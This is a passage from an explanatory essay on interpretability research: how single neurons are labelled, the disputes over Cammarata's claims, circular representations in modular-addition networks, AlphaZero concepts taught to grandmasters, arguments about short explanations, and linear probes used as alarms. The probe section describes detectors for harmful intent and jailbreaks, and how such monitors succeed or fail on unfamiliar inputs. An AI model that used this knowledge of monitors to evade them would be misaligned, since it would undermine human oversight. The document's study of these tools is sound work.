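The result also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly for stories of other voyages and for technologies of the period, such as steam engines. An auditor who looks only at the strongest activations would conclude that the neuron is about one ship. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and recommends treating them as a rough indication.

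Press reports compare these figures with those from a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, which could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. A sample of 500 is large enough, since chance would shift the result by about four percentage points either way. But the two percentages measure different things. In 2023 a neuron counted only if a language model could predict its activations well from a short, automatically generated description. In 2026 it counts if its activations have one main meaning. The *Titanic* neuron would pass the 2026 test but could fail the 2023 one, because the description "mentions the *Titanic*" does not predict a weak response to steam engines.

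The tools have also improved, so part of the increase may be real. To find out how much of it is, somebody would have to repeat the 2023 test with today's tools. Comparing 1.7% with 90% is even less reliable because the two figures also come from different models, and thezvi warns readers against this comparison.

### The objections

The essay had an unusually warm reception. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" suggested that people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Specialists were less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay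 gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied with a parable instead of accepting the conclusions. thezvi had the impression that the essay left him only slightly less pessimistic.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made the most specific criticisms. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The history of the "iy" neuron explains its functions, but a researcher who knew that it detected "iy" and "diy" would not have confidently guessed that it also detected "do it yourself". If auditors count any chain of plausible steps as a single meaning, they will find few neurons with more than one meaning.

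Nanda also worries about combinations. A neuron for pointed objects could be harmless by itself but, as Hindustan Times puts it, be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. The importance of combinations also explains how Hilton and Cammarata can both be roughly right. In a model whose layers take in 7,168 numbers, a single neuron of the modern kind has about 21,500 weights connecting it to the rest of the model, and a label such as "the *Titanic*" leaves out nearly all of that information.

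Cammarata has conceded some of this. He told *MIT Technology Review* that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. On the definition, he replies that the exact score matters little and that the important question is why different things activate the same neuron. If the network represents them as similar, a researcher can hope to find out how. He also expects understanding to get easier as more neurons are explained, because each explanation has to fit those around it, as in a crossword.

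### From labels to predictions

Most of these criticisms came before the technical paper that the essay promised. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published it on 10 November as *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. Their tests depend less on anyone's opinion about what counts as one thing.

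They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This gives some support to Cammarata's habit of concentrating on strong activations, since the model seems to rely on those most. However, the 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, so we can learn little from it about what the weak activations do on rare inputs, which is where a safety engineer would most want to know.

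AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Using only the description, another model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, since the description "American states" would probably pass for a neuron that fires only for Colorado, because most random passages don't mention any state.

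A harder test was to predict how strongly a neuron responds to each token. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. A model could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard if the descriptions merely sounded right.

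The paper's claim is more cautious than the essay's. It finds that most neurons have either one kind of use or one that matters far more than the rest, but that some really are polysemantic. The claim is no longer a hunch, which answers Potts, and the paper partly answers Nanda on definitions. It does less to settle his worry about combinations, because a good description of each neuron may not show what many of them do together.

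Some support has come from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron does not mention John.

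In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't rule out neurons that contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. They also found that several neurons usually have to change before the model gets a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. People may therefore be able to interpret even knowledge that is spread over many neurons.

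### Shapes that a label misses

Some concepts are easy to recognise but do not fit in a single neuron or direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months of the year around another.

A circle needs two dimensions. If Monday is at angle 0, each later day is about 51 degrees (360/7) further round. To work out which day comes two days after Saturday, a model can start at Saturday and turn about 103 degrees, past Sunday to Monday. A straight line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, and seven unrelated directions would not show which days are neighbours. When Engels and colleagues changed the position on the circle inside two of the models, the models' answers to such questions changed accordingly, so the models were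 using the circle. A researcher who correctly labelled one direction "Saturday" would still miss how the model calculates.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, describes a more elaborate case. A manifold here is a curve or surface in the space of activations. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku text with lines of a fixed width and studied how it determines when to start a new line. The model has to track how many characters are in the current line, although it receives text as tokens of varying length. They found that the model represents this count along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. It represents the line's width along a similar curve, and part of the network rotates one curve against the other so that they match when the line is nearly full.

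A sparse autoencoder breaks such a curve into many features, each active over a short range of counts. People could accurately label these features "about 20 characters", "about 30 characters" and so on, but they would have to study the features together to see that the network compares two lengths by rotating one curve relative to another.

Goodfire also studies such shapes. In *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, the company's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a method that recovers groups of dimensions instead of single directions. In image models, the feature for a rabbit occupies a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. For a video of a walking wolf, the activations change in step with the animal's movement. Balsam does not expect any one tool to be enough. He thinks neurons are already fairly easy to study but other parts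 of a model need other methods, so the company's work on geometry does not contradict Cammarata's essay.

The circle of days resembles a clock face, and people compare two lengths whenever they use a ruler. People can share these concepts too, at least once somebody has drawn them. This suggests that a dictionary with one entry per neuron or direction would leave out part of what people could understand.

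### Why the concepts might be the same

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and image models usually learn from photographs that people took and labelled, so it would be surprising if they learned none of our concepts. A stronger claim is that capable learners will arrive at similar concepts whatever they learn from, because they all have to model the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues defended a version of this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024).

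Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions, running the pictures through vision models and the captions through language models, and measured how closely the two kinds of model matched in which items they represented as most alike. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. The match was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 would be a complete match, and the researchers left open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. Even a complete match would show only that the networks resemble one another, and the concepts they share might be ones that people don't have.

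AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, provides a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained probes on its activations and found that it had acquired many concepts that human players use, such as threats and king safety. It also plays better than any human, so it may have learned something that players have not.

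In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for that knowledge. Before each move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers searched for directions in its activations that were consistently stronger along the chosen continuation than along the rejected ones, assuming that such a direction might represent a reason for the choice.

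Most candidate directions would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. To find new concepts, they kept directions that AlphaZero's games accounted for better than human games did. To test whether a student could learn a concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned it and trained that version on positions that illustrated the concept. They then checked whether it chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

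Four leading grandmasters took part in the final stage. They first tried to solve a set of positions unaided, then saw what AlphaZero would have played in them, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. Nobody had explained the concepts to them in words, so they had to work out from examples what AlphaZero's moves had in common.

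Because the study had four players and a small number of positions for each, practice or easier puzzles may account for part of the improvement. Schut and colleagues also discarded concepts that another network could not learn from examples. The experiment therefore shows that the best human players can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but it does not show whether they could learn the discarded ones, or whether ordinary players could learn any of them.

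### Giving the unfamiliar a name

In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata mentions a neuron for the righteous feeling people get when something they bought cheaply outperforms the expensive version. People recognise this feeling, though English has no word for it. He says neurons for such feelings and social cues are among the most common that he and his colleagues have found. A long phrase can describe one of these neurons, but an explanation involving fifty of them would be very hard to read.

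Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's proposal to invent new words would help here. They added a word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. One new word made the model's answers longer, and another made them more varied. They think a good new word is general enough to be useful in many situations and precise enough to be informative. Both words name ideas that people already had, so they show that a person and a model can come to use a new word in the same way, but not yet that such a word can express a concept that is new to the person.

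People and networks therefore demonstrably share concepts not only of objects such as cats and cars, but also of shapes and poses, the order of the days of the week, and shades of feeling that have no name. AlphaZero provides the best evidence that people can learn concepts they lacked from a network, but this evidence covers only a few selected concepts, and the students were experts.

The part that remains unexplained is harder to measure. It includes the 2–4% of poles that Cammarata and his colleagues do not understand, and the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues switched off with only a small loss in the model's performance. There may be much more that present tools do not detect. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, recalls Olah's remark that a large fraction of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". But not everything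 that is unexplained is beyond human comprehension. Neuron 4e:55 went unexplained for six years only because people lacked the idea of a V.

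## Does a trained network have a short explanation?

A list with a correct label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would have 307,200 entries. Reading it at one entry a minute, eight hours a day, would take 640 days, and the reader would have forgotten the first entries by the end. To understand the whole model, a person needs a much shorter explanation, which may not exist. A trained network could be like the odd-number lamp described earlier, which follows a one-line rule, or like the coin-toss lamp, which has no description much shorter than its full table.

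### Adding on a circle

The clearest example of a trained network with a short explanation is the small transformer, mentioned earlier, that learned modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network, which has roughly 225,000 weights, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 70 + 60 gives 17. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113) during training and learned to answer nearly all the others.

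The rule they found in the network adds numbers as angles on a circle, as the models described earlier do with the days of the week. On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are one step apart, and each step is 1/113 of a full turn. The network uses five circles at once. Each number is 14 steps past the previous one on the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps past it on the others.

On the first circle, 70 lies at 70 × 14 = 980 steps, which is eight full turns and 76 steps. The number 60 lies at 840 steps, which is seven full turns and 49 steps. The leftover 76 and 49 steps add up to 125, which is one full turn and 12 steps. The number 17 lies at 238 steps, which is two full turns and 12 steps, so its angle matches the combined angle of 70 and 60.

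The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on the circle. To add two angles in this form, it uses an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For 70 and 60 on the first circle, this gives (−0.468 × −0.914) − (−0.884 × 0.405) = 0.786, the cosine of the angle covered by 12 steps. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the angle of the sum, so an answer whose angle matches the sum's scores 1.

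One circle is not enough to separate 17 from 25, because 25 is only one step away from 17 on the first circle and scores 0.998. On the second circle, 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4. The trained network gives some circles more weight than others, but combining them separates the numbers in the same way.

Nanda and colleagues found that a formula with one term for each circle accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced its loss by 70%, so the parts of the scores that the formula left out had been making its performance slightly worse.

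This account is possible partly because of how the network was trained. At first the network memorised the sums it had seen and did not use the five frequencies. Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights, and the circles need smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or something like it, the network did not learn to answer new sums.

### The pizza and other methods

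A network can also add on a circle in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method above, which the paper calls the clock. Others averaged the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 12 + 1, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all give 1, and the midpoints of these pairs lie on the same line through the centre. A network can therefore find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza, so the paper calls this method the pizza.

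The pizza method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 12 and 6 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, the centre, even though 12 + 6 comes to 6 o'clock and 1 + 7 comes to 8. Networks make up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the six circles in a pizza network, it answered 32.8% of sums correctly. With three circles it answered 91.4% correctly, and with all six, 100%.

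Both methods can give perfect answers, so a researcher has to look inside the network or compare its scores to tell which one it uses. With the pizza method, the scores should shrink as the two numbers get closer to being opposite each other on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

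Many of their networks used neither method in a clean form. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this variety is superficial. It compares the networks' methods to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Because 113 is prime, remainders cannot split the problem up exactly, but each circle does something similar. In the modulo-113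 example above, the first circle narrows the answer to 17 and its neighbours on that circle, such as 9 and 25, and the other circles rule out the neighbours. McCracken and colleagues report this pattern in clocks, pizzas and other networks with up to four layers.

They also prove, for idealised neurons, that the number of circles needs to grow only slowly as the modulus grows. By their formula, four random circles are enough for addition modulo 113 if the right answer is to have at least an even chance of outscoring every wrong one by more than a tenth of its own score. Addition modulo one million takes 12 circles for the same odds and margin, even though there are nearly 80 million times as many sums. This explanation covers more networks than the clock or the pizza alone, but it gives less detail about how any one of them calculates.

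Part of the pizza networks' calculation remained unexplained until Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied the layer of neurons that turns the midpoint into an answer (*Modular addition without black-boxes*, 2024). Zhong and colleagues had checked what this layer does by running it on every possible input. Yip and colleagues object that such a check only produces a table of inputs and outputs, and becomes impractical when there are too many inputs. They found that the layer estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, with one neuron for each rectangle.

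Three numbers describe most of these neurons fairly well: a frequency, a position along the curve and the width of the rectangle. A table would need 118 numbers per neuron, one for each of the 59 possible inputs and 59 possible answers. Yip and colleagues used their account to bound the layer's error on all inputs without testing each one. The four studies span more than two years, and all concern networks that do a single kind of sum.

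### What may not shrink

People already knew a one-line rule for modular addition, but they have none for recognising a cat. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that networks for such tasks are easy to understand before training and very hard to understand afterwards. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand them. After training, the network has millions of learned weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog.

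Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. A player who follows three rules will never lose at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows how many rules it would take to play Go unbeatably, and whichever rules a player learns first, the rest still matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty of explaining a trained network briefly to the world it learns from. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but nobody could derive these facts from a general principle.

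This is a good reason to expect a long description of any network that has learned a lot, but a long description need not be hard to understand. An encyclopaedia is long, yet anyone who knows the alphabet can find things in it. If a network stores facts about balloons in the same way as facts about kites, a short account could explain how it stores and retrieves them, and the facts themselves could be listed separately. Go is a harder case because a strong player's judgement of a position is not a list of separate facts.

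Go also shows that a useful explanation must save its reader most of the calculation, as well as being short. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, so in principle a few pages of training code and the number that starts the random-number generator determine all of its weights. Together they are a short and complete description of the trained network. But someone who wanted to know why the network prefers a particular move would have to repeat the training, and the resulting weights still wouldn't explain the preference.

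Lillicrap and Kording recommend understanding how a network learned instead, but this is also hard if it includes knowing what the network learned from. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) calculates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the training text of GPT-3, a 2020 language model.

Lillicrap and Kording also report that, as of 2019, engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers. They allow that somebody may yet find a compact description, and they suggest looking for a proof that none exists.

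Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is another common source of pessimism. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, recalled that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which then lost to programs that relied on search and learning. He concluded, in a line that Sarkar quotes, that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He also thought that the contents of minds are too complex to describe simply. The history he tells shows that people could not write down in advance what these programs needed to know, but people might still be able to read it out afterwards. Nanda and colleagues, for example, found circles in their network that they had not built into it.

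Sarkar's argument, like Schwartz's, is about size. Sarkar says people can take in only so much, so explanations have to leave out more as models grow. But for modular addition, the number of circles grows much more slowly than the number of sums.

Stephen Wolfram gives a reason why a trained network might have no short explanation. In "What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?" (2024), he trained very simple systems, such as rows of cells that change colour according to fixed rules, by making random changes and keeping those that helped. The systems learned their tasks, but he saw no general method in how they worked. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around instead of from bricks. His view draws on his idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run every step.

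Some processes seem to have no shortcut but do have one. Suppose a long row of cells is white except for one black cell, and at each step a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. The rule produces an intricate pattern, but a short proof shows that after 1,024 steps only two cells are black, each 1,024 places from the start. In 2019, Wolfram offered prizes for answering open questions about a slightly different rule, Rule 30, including whether it has a shortcut. His experiments show that training can produce systems in which an expert sees no method. Proving that no method exists is much harder, even for a rule that can be written on one line.

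In their AI Frontiers essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can explain a model that fills terabytes briefly enough for a person to grasp, and they point to a series of interpretability methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. For example, in a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, Tom Lieberum and colleagues identified components that help the model choose the right letter in multiple-choice questions. Their explanation worked for the usual A, B, C and D but only partly for other letters.

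This record suggests that short explanations are hard to find, and it should make people doubt promises of quick success. It is weaker evidence that none exist, because most of the methods looked for explanations in terms of small parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend studying models at a higher level, as meteorologists study weather systems without following each molecule. That approach also depends on there being a short explanation, though of a different kind. Lillicrap and Kording question the comparison with physics. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its molecules are interchangeable, while each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry traces of a lifetime's experience.

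### What optimists assume

These arguments don't prove that large models lack short explanations, and optimists haven't proved that such explanations exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the optimistic view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It applies to any intelligence "with implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". The strong version holds that "everything important for the behaviour" of such an intelligence is "human-understandable". The weak version claims this only for "most important behaviour".

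Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "implicit explanatory knowledge" to mean the internal structure that lets a network handle new cases instead of repeating memorised ones. An "explanatory complexity class" would be a group of intelligences that can all understand one another, but they leave its definition to future work. They call a concept alien if a network can use it but nobody can translate it into terms that people understand. The principle is, in effect, that few alien concepts matter to what a network does. They consider the weak version of the principle a precondition for mechanistic interpretability, and say that they offer no argument that it is true.

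The principle is hard to test without a definition of the class. If researchers failed to understand a network, a defender could reply that the network belonged to a different class from people. The principle also allows people unlimited time, memory aids and "good, concise explanations". It therefore assumes that concise explanations exist, which is the point in dispute.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare their idea with the well-known result that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. A person with enough paper can also imitate a computer. Working out the next token of DeepSeek-V4 by hand would take about 1,550 years at one weight per second, and the person would learn almost nothing about how the model works despite imitating it perfectly.

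The evidence for optimism comes from cases such as modular addition and the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. In both, researchers chose something they had a good chance of explaining. The weak version also needs a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". For modular addition, a formula that explained 95% of the variation was enough because the rest wasn't useful. A set of rules that chose the right move in Go 95% of the time would make about five mistakes in every hundred moves, and a strong opponent could exploit them.

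### Two kinds of cost

An explanation can fail because it is too long or because its reader lacks the concepts it uses. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose measuring these separately. They measure an explanation by its description length, the number of binary digits (bits) needed to write it down, and divide this into two costs:

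description length = structural cost + interpretation cost

Explaining a network requires describing each part and how the parts connect, and relating those parts to concepts the reader already has.

For addition modulo 113, a table of all 12,769 sums needs about seven bits per answer, or roughly 87,000 bits. Its structural cost is high, but its interpretation cost is almost zero, since a child can read "70 + 60 gives 17". The five circles have a much lower structural cost because a short formula and five frequencies replace the table. Their interpretation cost is higher for someone who has never studied trigonometry, but learning it once is enough to follow all 12,769 sums. Gauderis and colleagues prove that dividing a network into different parts gives a shorter total description exactly when structural cost falls by at least as much as any rise in interpretation cost.

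An even shorter description is "it adds modulo 113". Gauderis and colleagues exclude it by requiring an explanation to contain enough detail to reconstruct what each part does, within a tolerance the user chooses. This requirement also excludes a table of answers.

The split helps separate two complaints about neural networks. The structural cost depends on the network, so if the shortest possible description of its parts is long, it is long for everyone, although a machine may have no trouble reading it. The interpretation cost depends on the reader and can change. The new words that Hewitt and colleagues propose would reduce it, and so would a course in trigonometry. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about Go mainly concerns structural cost, while alien concepts would have an interpretation cost too high for people ever to understand them.

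A network divided into simple parts can still have a high structural cost. According to a theorem cited by Gauderis and colleagues, a network can approximate any efficiently computable function by combining many small functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. Each small function might even stay within the limit of four variables discussed earlier, but there could be billions of them, just as a computer chip has billions of simple switches.

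In practice, the structural cost and the interpretation cost are hard to separate. Nobody has a good measure of the interpretation cost, so Gauderis and colleagues suggest letting a computer minimise the structural cost while giving shorter codes to the kinds of structure they expect people to find easy, such as those with few active parts. This builds a guess about human taste into the structural cost. A network might then have a high structural cost because it is unlike anything people find natural, even if another code could describe it briefly.

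Gauderis and colleagues don't assume that Explanatory Optimism is true. If a search finds no shorter description of a network under a code of this kind, they take that as a sign that the principle fails for that network. That conclusion is justified only if the search would have found a shorter description if one existed.

### Limits that apply to machines too

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard such searches can be. One typical task is to find the smallest group of neurons that can produce a network's behaviour without the others. In a layer of 512 neurons, the number of possible groups has 155 digits, so no computer could try them all. They proved that many tasks of this kind are intractable, which means that no program can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks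 grow, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. In many versions, accepting an approximate answer does not help.

These results apply to AI systems as much as to people, but they concern the worst cases, and trained networks may be easier. Nanda and colleagues found the circles without trying every group of neurons, because a regular pattern in the weights pointed to them. Adolfi and colleagues also identified more modest questions that a program can answer efficiently.

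The proof that Lillicrap and Kording hoped for faces another limit. In the 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that, above a certain length, any fixed set of axioms can never prove that a particular object has no shorter description, even though almost all sufficiently large objects have none. His theorem covers all descriptions, however long they take to use. If an explanation must also be quick to use, a computer could in principle test every candidate, but there would be far too many to test in practice.

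A search may also find more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that different groups of neurons in the same network could each reproduce its behaviour. One group could have several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the usual tests for matching the network.

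A network with four neurons can show how this happens. Suppose it has to say yes when exactly one of its two inputs, x and y, is 1 and the other is 0:

P = ReLU(x + y)  Q = ReLU(x + y − 1)  R = ReLU(x − y)  S = ReLU(y − x)

The network outputs yes if P − 2Q + R + S is above ½. It still gives the right answer in all four cases using only P and Q, or only R and S. The explanation would be that it counts the ones and cancels the result if there are two, if we keep P and Q, or that it checks whether either input is larger than the other, if we keep R and S. Even P could be labelled "how many inputs are 1" or "at least one input is 1", and both labels lead to the right answers.

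Each explanation here uses two neurons, so we can't choose between them by length. Gauderis and colleagues mention a more general result by Sutter and colleagues (2025), who showed that researchers can match any algorithm to any network unless they assume that networks represent features as straight directions.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict or control a network. Even then, an engineer may need to know about the alternatives. Someone who had found only P and Q would expect the network to fail without P, but it would still answer every case correctly.

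## Can an analysis work without being told as a story?

An engineer deciding whether to release a chatbot mainly needs to know how often it will do something harmful and whether an alarm can go off beforehand, and may not care which of several explanations of the chatbot is right. An analysis could answer both questions with numbers. Probes already do so for large models. Mathematical proofs and a newer kind of estimate could provide more, but so far they work only on very small or very simple networks.

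### A probe as an alarm

A linear probe multiplies each of a network's activations by a weight of its own, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations for one input, and the w's and b are the probe's parameters. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations from inputs that people have labelled, and a program adjusts the w's and b until p is close to 1 for inputs with the property and close to 0 for the others.

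Suppose a layer has three activations, and a probe for requests to help with a crime has the weights 1.2, 0.8 and −2 and the constant −0.1. A request that produces the activations (2, −1, 0.5) gets a total of 2.4 − 0.8 − 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.5, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a probability of 0.62. A request that produces (3, 1, 0.5) gets a total of 3.3, which gives a probability of 0.96. If the alarm goes off above 0.9, only the second request triggers it. In a real model the sum has thousands of terms, and it can be calculated without naming any of them.

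A researcher who wants a probe that people can read can instead build it from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two kinds of probe before their team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in 2025. The task was to recognise users with harmful intentions. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. The data also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

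The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features it could, and it also worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had thought the opposite might happen, because a probe with only a few meaningful features is less able to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

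They also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. It too did worse on the unfamiliar examples, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a tweet was happy. They tested whether a researcher who already had five ordinary methods would benefit from adding autoencoder probes. With plenty of training data, the researcher would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 of the tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Autoencoder probes also brought no meaningful improvement on average when there were few examples, very unequal groups or wrong labels, conditions in which the team had expected readable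 features to help. When the test data differed in kind from the training data, the autoencoder probes often did worse than an ordinary probe.

An earlier study had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how such a result can arise. When both kinds of probe read only the last token of a text, the autoencoder probe did better on 2.2% of the tasks. When only the autoencoder probe could use the whole text, it did better on 19.6%. When both could use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that they had wanted the autoencoders to win and were "initially tricked by promising results".

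These comparisons measure how much performance is lost to readability with one tool, on tasks where people already know what to look for. They are also not fully independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both. Later work suggests that much of the loss may come from the tool. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, even though the rebuilt activations accounted for about 71% of the variance. A method that found the right features might lose much less performance.

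*Position*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, accepts that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argues that they are especially good at discovering unknown ones. A probe can't discover unknown concepts, because it is trained to detect only the property given in its labels.

### What the alarm responds to

A probe can score well for a bad reason. One task in Kantamneni and colleagues' collection was to tell ChatGPT's writing from people's. They scored a probe by its chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. A single autoencoder feature reached 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In this collection, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and people's with a space.

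The ordinary probe had learned the same thing. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. A school that used it to catch cheating would be accusing students because of their punctuation. More tests on the same collection would not have revealed the problem, because the test examples had the same accidental formatting pattern.

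Smith and colleagues found similar accidents in their own data, such as requests that ended in brackets. The readable features helped them find these quickly, and they cleaned up the data before comparing the probes. The ordinary probe did better than the readable features in that comparison, but they note that the cleanup may have helped it, since it could otherwise have learned to detect brackets.

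A readable label doesn't prevent such errors either. One feature in Kantamneni and colleagues' study was labeled "mentions of living rooms" and scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences. Its score dropped to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Even a probe that detects the right property shows only that the activations contain the information, not what the network does with it. A probe used as an alarm can sometimes work without that knowledge. But training it requires labelled examples similar to the inputs it will monitor, and there may be none for the failures that worry engineers most.

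### Proofs that nobody has to read

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. *Provably Safe Systems*, a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposed that AI systems should write proofs that other AI systems meet requirements set by people. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but a simple program can check one by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. People would need to trust the checker and choose what to prove, but they wouldn't need to follow the proof.

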